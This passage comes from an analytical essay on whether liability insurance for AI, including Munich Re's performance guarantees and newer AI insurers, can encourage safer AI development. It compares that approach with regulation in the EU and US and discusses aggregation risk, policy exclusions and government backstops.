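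Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for narrow, established uses of AI, such as performance guarantees. Their criticism applies less to Munich Re's guarantees than to cyber insurance, because the guarantees depend on test results and a measured error rate, which a developer can't improve by giving cleverer answers on a form. But Berger's product also avoids much of their criticism because it covers so little of the problem. Schwarcz and Wolff say that guarantees don't address the safety risks that people hope liability insurance will reduce.

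### Signs that cyber insurers improved

The record of cyber insurance is more mixed than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), which draws on interviews with underwriters and on US regulatory filings, reports that a client's security affects its premium, but also that a client can exaggerate its security to get a discount. The insurer can audit the client after a claim and refuse to pay if the client lied, but the audit costs money even when the client was honest. Discounts may therefore reward what clients say about their security as much as the security itself.

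Insurers have also learned something about which protections matter. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' claims with their questionnaire answers about 12 security measures, according to Radical Compliance's *More Help on Key Cyber Controls*. Marsh McLennan (2023) reported that organisations which automatically applied secure settings to their servers and operating systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. In *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the company found that the likelihood of a breach was 10% lower for each increase of about 25 percentage points in the share of computers with intrusion-detection software.

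These figures are correlations, and a company that configures its servers well is probably well run in other ways. Marsh McLennan also sells insurance and security advice, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. The figures suggest which measures work, but they don't show that insurance led anyone to adopt them.

The conditions insurers now impose would be better evidence that insurance makes companies more careful. Trout writes that cyber insurers have agreed on requiring certain measures, including multi-factor authentication, and now continuously scan clients' systems for weaknesses. A requirement can change a client's behaviour even when the premium doesn't. But some clients would have adopted the measures anyway, and Trout doesn't compare them with similar uninsured companies.

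He also defends crude premiums. If an insurer charges by company size and scale of deployment, a developer pays more when it deploys its models more widely, even if nobody can measure how safe they are. This could slow a reckless expansion, but it gives the developer no reason to make any particular model safer, and Berger's argument depends on insurance providing that reason.

### What monitoring did for drivers

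The strongest study of insurers changing their customers' behaviour is about car insurance. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) examined a programme at a large US insurer, using records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and drivers could see how they were doing. Those with good scores got a lower premium at renewal.

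Volunteers might have been better drivers to begin with, so Jin and Vasserman compared how each volunteer's claims changed once monitoring ended with how unmonitored customers' claims changed over the same periods. The volunteers made 23% fewer claims during the monitored period. Since the device was in the car for only 142 days on average, Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full six months would have cut claims by about 30%. They found no similar difference between the groups in later periods, when nobody was monitored.

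Changed behaviour explained 64% of the gap in claims between the two groups in the first period. The rest came from safer drivers choosing to take part. Berger's claims record has the same selection problem, but he has published nothing that would let anyone separate the two effects.

At their first renewal, monitored drivers paid only about 7% less on average than they would have without the programme. This suggests that even a modest price difference can matter, at least when people get frequent feedback. Jin and Vasserman couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from drivers knowing they were being watched.

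Everyone in the study had insurance, so the study shows that monitoring makes insured drivers safer, not that insurance does. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, in a 2004 study that Trout cites, found strong evidence that car insurance itself creates moral hazard. Drivers' improvement ended when the monitoring did, and the result applies only to volunteers. About 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked monitoring enough to give up $93 to avoid it.

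The closest equivalent for AI would be an insurer that tracked a model's error rate during the policy and rewarded quick retraining. A developer has less control over that rate than a driver has over braking, but it controls how soon it notices a problem. Developers may dislike the scrutiny as much as drivers do. Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the techUK panel that many companies had chosen cyber insurers that asked fewer questions.

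### Pricing from lawsuits

Another difficulty is that an AI liability insurer pays for successful lawsuits rather than for harm itself, so it can save money either by preventing harm or by making its clients harder to sue. Trout, who is otherwise optimistic, concedes that "sometimes lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety". He cites research on insurance against employees' lawsuits, in which insurers focused on teaching employers how to avoid being sued. An insurer of AI hiring models could easily do the same.

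Some insurers base their prices on broad trends in litigation. Szpruch told the panel that this is unlikely to encourage safer systems. If lawsuits over hiring software become more common, such an insurer will charge every vendor of hiring software more, including one that has just removed a bias from its model. That vendor's premium would fall only if the insurer tested the model.

Armilla AI, which sells AI liability insurance, says it does test systems, and its representative on the panel, Philip Dawson, described assessments of each one. In the panel's written answers, Armilla added that it had declined some applicants with immature controls and that it often sends applicants it turns down to advisers who can help them become insurable. Armilla didn't describe an applicant that followed the advice and came back, though one would be a good example of insurance improving an AI company's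 practices.

AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist founded, makes a similar case. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that small vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and must adopt the insurer's required safeguards to be insured. They name no vendor that added a safeguard for this reason.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI developers become more careful once they are insured. Armilla's *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* comes closest, but it covers the policies insurers offer, not how their clients behave. Munich Re could use its own records to compare how quickly clients noticed and repaired failing models before and after they bought cover. It could then compare those results with the results for similar developers that applied but never bought a policy.

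## Can insurance do the work of regulation?

Berger doesn't propose that insurance replace regulation. In his interview with Emerj on global AI rules, he said that the European Union sets requirements before harm occurs, while the United States relies more on lawsuits to establish what companies owe the people their AI affects. Complying with both systems is a burden, but he thought it makes companies think more clearly about risk. Court cases also help by establishing who has to pay for an AI's errors. He thinks this should mainly be the company using the AI, and perhaps its developer, rather than the people harmed by the errors.

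Insurance is only one part of the risk management Berger describes. A company decides how much risk it can tolerate, takes precautions that may go beyond what the law requires, and considers insurance for the liability that remains. He told Computer Weekly that regulation would probably encourage companies to follow common guidelines, and that standard market practice would develop as it had in cyber insurance.

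Munich Re made a stronger claim in *Insuring Generative AI*, writing that insurers' risk assessments could help create industry standards, "making the AI environment safer without unnecessary overregulation". Berger isn't listed as a contact in the paper, so the claim is the company's rather than his. In the same paper, Munich Re expects future court decisions and regulations to help insurers estimate the risk of discrimination, so even on its account, insurers need public law to do their job well.

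The best precedent for Munich Re's claim is fire safety, where insurers and governments worked together. Gregory Allen describes it in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building law. But the codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Insurers then grade how strictly each community enforces its code and use the grades to set their prices.

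### Why liability comes first

A company needs liability insurance only if somebody can make it pay for the harm its AI does. Berger's example was the airline chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused.

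Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

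According to Emerj's article, the model hallucinated the policy and Air Canada had not built it. The tribunal's decision establishes neither point. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

No airline needs insurance against a single claim for C$812, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and 10,000 such awards would cost about C$8.1 million. That risk gives a company a reason to improve its chatbot and to insure against the errors it can't prevent. It may be cheaper, though, for the company to rewrite its terms and conditions to limit its liability. Air Canada claimed that its terms protected it, but it never gave the tribunal a copy.

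Contracts also affect which company has a reason to buy insurance. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A retailer that paid $50,000 in that period and lost a $5 million lawsuit over the model's answers could usually recover no more than $50,000 from OpenAI. Copyright claims are an exception, because OpenAI and several competitors promise to cover them. For most other harms, the retailer needs the insurance, even though only the developer can retrain the model. The retailer's insurer can influence which model the retailer buys and how the retailer uses it, but has little influence over how the developer builds it.

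### Insurance and law compared

Insurance applies only to companies that want it and that an insurer will accept, whereas a law applies to every company within its scope. That scope can be narrow. Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois are aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reports that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and that the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not cover a start-up that sells a fraud-detection model to banks.

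The EU's AI Act reaches many more companies, but its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring don't apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The first model Munich Re insured was a fraud detector, so it would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Insurance can therefore reach systems that legislators chose to exempt.

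Insurers can also set standards faster, because a vendor and its insurer can agree on an error rate as soon as they have enough test data. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and cites delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons for changing the Act. But an error rate that suits a bank and its software vendor may not suit the bank's customers, who have no say in it.

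The state laws leave much of the standard to developers, who write and publish their own safety frameworks. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state, although CSIS says New York has one too. CSIS objects that Illinois neither licenses the auditors nor sets standards for their independence, so developers may choose lenient auditors. An insurer has a stronger reason than a hired auditor to find faults, because it has to pay claims caused by the faults it misses.

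Laws do more than insurance to inform the public. New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. Under amendments published by the Council of the EU (2026), the European Commission's AI Office must publish its decisions against companies that break the rules it enforces, including their names and penalties. An insurer normally keeps its clients' test results and claims private. If it learns that a popular model is failing, it can raise its prices without telling its competitors why.

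Harm to outsiders matters to an insurer only if somebody can make its client pay for it. Munich Re's paper unintentionally illustrates this. It suggests that insurers could set guidelines for how much energy and water developers use in training, but it also says that Munich Re doesn't insure environmental risks. An insurer that loses nothing when a developer ignores such a guideline has little reason to enforce it.

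A legislature can forbid a harm even if no victim ever sues. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented. The Act's highest fine, which applies only to banned practices, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Article 99*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's article on penalties. Emerj's article incorrectly gives the fixed amount as €40 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €700 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer above the state's revenue threshold.

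The EU has also made it easier for some victims to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that its maker was negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant couldn't use it. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the new directive keeps the limitations that made the 1985 directive largely ineffective. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

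Insurers and regulators differ most in their power to stop a dangerous system. An insurer can refuse cover, but the company can usually keep running its model uninsured. A refusal stops an activity only when somebody else requires insurance. CSIS gives the example of Iranian oil in 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for most of the tankers carrying it. Nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured ships, so Iran's exports fell sharply. No comparable rule keeps uninsured AI off the market, though business customers often require suppliers to have insurance.

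Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to the most advanced models, require precautions and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office prefers to use these powers only if technical discussions fail. For AI systems it supervises directly, it can also impose daily penalties, enter company premises and copy data, whereas an insurer sees only what its client agrees to show.

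### When one flaw causes many losses

Berger describes a risk that is hard for a private insurer to carry, which he calls aggregation risk. He told Emerj that discrimination tends to be less systematic when people make hiring or lending decisions. A biased model applies the same bias to everyone it assesses, and if many companies build on the same foundation model, they may all discriminate against the same groups at once.

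Insurers worry about losses that hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $1 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than five in one year is only about one in 2,000. If every client uses the same model and a single flaw causes all the losses, the average stays the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $100 million in a year and must hold enough capital to pay it.

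Berger advises companies to use different foundation models for similar tasks. He suggests choosing a slightly weaker model if it is less closely related to the ones a company already uses. That choice costs money. Suppose a company makes a million decisions a year, and its best model is wrong in 0.8% of them. If the company gives half of the decisions to a model that is wrong in 0.9%, it will make 500 more errors a year. At $500 per error, those extra errors would cost $250,000.

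In return, a flaw in one model can affect only half of the decisions. But either model can fail, so a failure of this smaller size is about twice as likely. Diversification therefore reduces the worst loss but not the average loss. It makes the most sense for a company that might not survive a complete failure. The protection is weaker if the two models share training data and therefore some of their flaws.

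The advice helps the insurer less, because the insurer's problem is that separate clients choose the same model. If one foundation model is clearly the best, each company has a reason to use it, whatever its competitors do. An insurer could charge more to cover the most popular models, so that clients pay for the risk they add. Berger didn't propose this in the interview.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

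In a 2025 report for the Geneva Association, Jia and colleagues tested generative AI against nine criteria of insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. They found three main problems: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is also large, and customers know far more about their AI than insurers do. CSIS illustrates the range of losses with the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay and the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

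Berger's performance guarantees avoid much of this. The insurer knows the task, sees the test results and sets a limit on what it will pay. Munich Re contrasts aiSure with traditional catastrophe insurance. The guarantees are insurable partly because they leave out the losses that most concern regulators.

Companies have mostly relied on ordinary business policies to cover other AI losses. Munich Re noted in a paper from about 2023 that these policies seldom excluded AI, so insurers might be covering losses they had never priced. Many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI losses. More than 60 insurance groups had filed requests to do so, and US state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests, according to an April 2026 article in The Information cited by CSIS. Under the exclusion proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, an alleged use of AI is enough to rule out cover, so a company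 could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

CSIS concludes that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", but its figures don't show how far insurers have withdrawn. The 80% is a share of requests, not of policies, and an approved exclusion may never appear in a policy. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own. CSIS also relies on a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations count as excluded. Yet a company needs only one policy that covers each risk, so if its cyber policy covers a data breach, it doesn't matter much that its other policies don't.

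New products are filling part of the gap. In February 2026, Mosaic and Munich Re announced €15 million in cover for defined performance failures that cyber and technology policies don't usually include (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). According to CSIS, Armilla's insurance pays up to $25 million and AIUC's up to $50 million. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

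Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, expect the market to solve the problem. According to CSIS, they argue that ordinary policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialised market will grow, as one did for cyberattacks. The new products support their prediction, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

Exclusions could even make AI safer by reducing moral hazard. A company that has to bear its own losses has more reason to choose a reliable model, test it and have people check its answers.

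That reply is strongest for large companies that can judge a model's quality and could pay for the harm it does. A small company often can't inspect the model it uses, and a single lawsuit might bankrupt it, leaving the victim unpaid. A clause as broad as Berkley's also removes cover from companies with safe models. Those companies may avoid AI altogether, even where it would make fewer mistakes than their staff.

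### Losses larger than the company

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Suppose a developer has assets of $1 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger entirely, though everyone else would be much better off if it did.

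Voluntary insurance doesn't solve this. Full cover would cost the developer more than $100 million a year to protect against an expected loss of $10 million. It might insure only its own $1 billion, but then its insurer would also ignore the other $9 billion. Trout's proposed mandate would make the largest developers buy more cover, but someone would still have to supply it.

CSIS proposes that the government insure the largest losses, as it has done for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurance would pay first, then a fund financed by the AI industry, and finally the government. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and partners from the insurance and AI industries, which suggests about $500 million in private insurance and tens of billions for the fund. Nuclear operators pay into their shared fund after an accident, even if it happened at another operator's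 plant. A similar rule could give AI developers a reason to object when a competitor takes reckless risks.

The government's layer would help to compensate victims, but it could also weaken the incentives in the layers below it. An insurer whose losses stop at $500 million has little reason to look for flaws that could cost $50 billion. A free guarantee can encourage risk even if nobody ever claims on it, because it lets developers buy cover at a price that ignores the worst outcomes. This applies even in the case where CSIS argues that the scheme "thus would cost nothing", because private insurers manage well on their own and the government never has to pay. CSIS also cites a warning from the AIUC report that federal terrorism insurance has worked as a subsidy and created moral hazard. Charging developers for the government's layer according to their risk would reduce this problem, though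 somebody would first have to measure that risk.

It would also be harder to decide when the government should pay. A nuclear accident happens at one known plant, but a flawed AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies over several months. Lawyers could argue for years about whether those losses were a single event. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance what would trigger payment and to collect data on AI incidents before setting up the scheme, which seems sensible.

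A federal agency also supervises every US nuclear plant, so the government doesn't rely on insurers alone to prevent accidents it may have to pay for. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the CSIS report. Connecticut has authorised a trial with up to five such organisations from July 2027. Companies whose systems pass will be able to use the result as evidence in court, but taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail can stay out.
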